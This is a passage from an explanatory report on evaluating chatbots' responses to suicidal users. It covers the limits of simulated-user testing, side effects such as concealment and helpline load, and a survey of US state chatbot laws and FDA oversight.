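Measuring suicidal thoughts after a month is a compromise: it is closer to what matters than a button press, and it needs a trial of manageable size. If only 60% of people answer the follow-up survey, the trial has to enrol 2,600 people per group to get 1,560 answers. Enrolling more people makes the estimate more precise, but it doesn't remove the bias that arises if different kinds of people reply in each group.

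### Why simulated users can mislead

A company can run thousands of simulated conversations overnight without putting anyone at risk, but an experiment on medical advice shows that they can miss things a trial would catch. In *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean and colleagues gave about 1,300 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where they should seek care. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever source they would normally use at home.

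When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People working with the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The models alone identified the right level of care 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time.

Some people didn't tell the models about important symptoms. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of the conversations, but people didn't always pick it out from the other suggestions.

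Bean and colleagues then replaced the people with language models playing patients. These simulated users named a relevant condition about 61% of the time, far more often than the real people did, presumably because they described symptoms more completely and read the replies more closely. A company that had tested only with simulated users would have expected a much better result than its real users got.

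The participants were acting out invented cases, and the three models are now old. A newer model that asked more questions might close some of the gap. But a suicidal user is likely to be less forthcoming than a healthy volunteer following a script, and a simulated user can't show whether a real one would make a phone call. Simulations are good for finding faults before release and for checking that an update hasn't broken something. They can estimate detection and the quality of the offer, but not uptake, contact or benefit.

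### Side effects to measure

Suppose a company starts alerting users' relatives, and explicit talk of suicide in its chats falls by 20%. The company couldn't tell from its logs whether users were less distressed, were hiding their distress, or had moved to another chatbot.

A confidential survey outside the app can help detect **hidden distress**. If reports of suicidal thoughts fall in the chat but not in the survey, people are probably concealing them from the chatbot. The ResourceBot results are weak evidence that mild responses don't lead people to do this. Participants' ratings of suicidal intent didn't fall over the two weeks, as they might have if people were trying to avoid the tool, and they rated their comfort with answering honestly at 4.3 out of 5. But they were anonymous, and the consent form told them that nobody was monitoring their answers live. Phone calls may lead to more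 concealment, as Sona's researchers suspected, but Coppersmith and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed.

The company can check whether people are **leaving for a less careful product** by comparing how many stop using the chatbot in each group of a trial and asking them what they use instead. Researchers usually treat people who leave as missing data, but here the number who leave is also a result. Someone who leaves a cautious assistant for one of the companion apps that rarely mention a crisis line may be in more danger than before, while the first company's safety figures improve.

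Successful referrals can also increase the **load on crisis services**. If 1.8 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, raising uptake by 4.4 percentage points would add about 79,000 contacts a week to helplines around the world. A trial that randomises users could miss the harm from this extra load, because both groups and everyone else wait in the same queue. The company could instead introduce the change in some regions first and ask the helplines there how waiting times and unanswered calls had changed.

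### What the law requires

In the United States, states have made most of the rules. The lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, counted 11 states with chatbot laws in June 2026, and the local news site KQ2 listed 15 by mid-July. The laws apply to whichever company offers the chatbot to the public, even if another company made the model. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that every companion-chatbot law passed by June required a protocol for referring suicidal users to crisis services. The laws in Connecticut and Rhode Island also cover threats to others, and those in Georgia and Washington also cover eating disorders.

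The main laws differ in whether a company must offer help, involve a human or measure a result:

| Law or proceeding | Offer of help | Human | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 (2025) | Yes | No | No, only a count of referrals |
| California SB 1119, "Adam's Law" (2026) | Yes, for children | If danger is imminent, a notice to a parent or a direct route to a helpline | Partly, through audits and user tests |
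| New York companion law (2025) | Yes | No | No |
| Oregon SB 1546 (2026) | Yes, with a further response if the danger continues | No | No, only a count of referrals |
| Washington HB 2225 (2026) | Yes | Optional | No, only a count of referrals |
| Illinois AI therapy law (2025) | No | Yes, a licensed professional | No |
| FDA advisory meeting (November 2025) | No | No | No |

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars companies from running a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

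From July 2027, companies must also report annually how many of these notices they issued in the previous calendar year. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data. In the invented example above, the reported number would be about 6,000 whether the system helped 72 people or 144. The law also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it doesn't define them or make companies report how accurate they are.

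An earlier draft of the law would have produced more useful figures. According to a California Legislature analysis, companies would have had to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. Comparing the first count with the number of referrals would have shown roughly how often a detected user was offered one. The second count could have exposed a dangerous product. A California State Assembly summary of the draft also describes regular outside audits. The law that passed includes neither the audits nor the two reporting requirements.

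Audits returned in September 2026 with SB 1119, which the legislature named after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that OpenAI supported the law and that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The law's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), gives companies more choice. From July 2027, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by a child must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's (unless that would risk serious harm to the child), give the child a direct connection to 988 or a similar helpline, or do both.

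A button like the one on Gemini's crisis card might therefore be enough, and the company might never alert anyone. This makes sense for a child whose parents are the danger, but it doesn't help a child who ignores the button. A company that learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

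Adam's Law also comes closest to requiring a measured result. By January 2028, companies must test with representative samples of children and parents whether people can find and use the safety features. Independent audits, due from 2029, must document tests of whether the company's safeguards work. But the law doesn't require those tests to involve real users or measure whether anyone was better off, so simulated conversations might satisfy it. Companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt from the audits until 2032, which could leave out many companion apps. The full audit reports will stay confidential, and only a high-level summary will appear on the company's website.

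### New York, Oregon and Washington

New York's companion law requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and a notice that refers the user to a crisis service (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). This provision doesn't require companies to involve a person or count referrals. According to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), the state added a second law in October 2026 that bans a dozen "unsafe" features for users under 18, starting in January 2027. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) lists encouraging self-harm and pretending to be human among them. Both articles describe bans and age checks rather than a duty to bring in a person or measure an outcome.

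Oregon's law is the only one of these that directly addresses a referral that fails. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires the chatbot to give a suicidal user contact details and a link for 988, or for a youth line if the company identifies the user as under 25. If the user continues to express suicidal thoughts, the company must have used "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide what the chatbot does next. That could mean asking why the user hasn't called, as Koko did, or bringing in a clinician, but the law requires neither. Companies must publish how many referrals they make each year, but not how many people needed the further response. The law takes effect in January 2027, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

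Washington's law requires "automated or human-mediated responses" that refer users to crisis resources, as quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), so companies can choose whether to involve a human. Companies must also publish the number of referral notices from the previous year, according to the law firm Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*.

These duties may not cover every chatbot that people use in a crisis. California's definition includes systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which could apply to a general assistant. Oregon's covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship, partly by asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, so an assistant that only responds may fall outside it. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover publicly available services whose main purpose is to simulate human conversation,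 whether or not they are companions.

### Illinois and the FDA

Illinois took a different approach in August 2025 with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which reserves therapy for licensed professionals. They may use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks, but they may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. Having a clinician monitor a therapy chatbot would therefore not be enough to comply. The law doesn't require anyone to measure whether the professional's review catches errors, and it doesn't cover what a general assistant should do when a user mentions suicide.

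Tennessee has a narrower rule, in force since July 2026, that bans AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals but doesn't provide users with a real one.

On 6 November 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, met with outside advisers to discuss mental-health devices that use generative AI. The advisers considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression, including what evidence its maker should provide before selling it and how to monitor it afterwards. Their advice isn't binding, so the meeting created no duty to offer a referral, employ a clinician or measure an outcome.

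Most of the state laws don't require companies to show that their chatbots are safe and work, but the FDA can require this of the maker of a medical device. Adam's Law relies on that power. It bars companion chatbots from trying to diagnose or treat a child unless they are designed for that purpose and the FDA regulates them as medical devices. But whether a product counts as a device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do, so a company that sells a chatbot as a general assistant can avoid providing this evidence, even if millions of people use it to talk about suicide.
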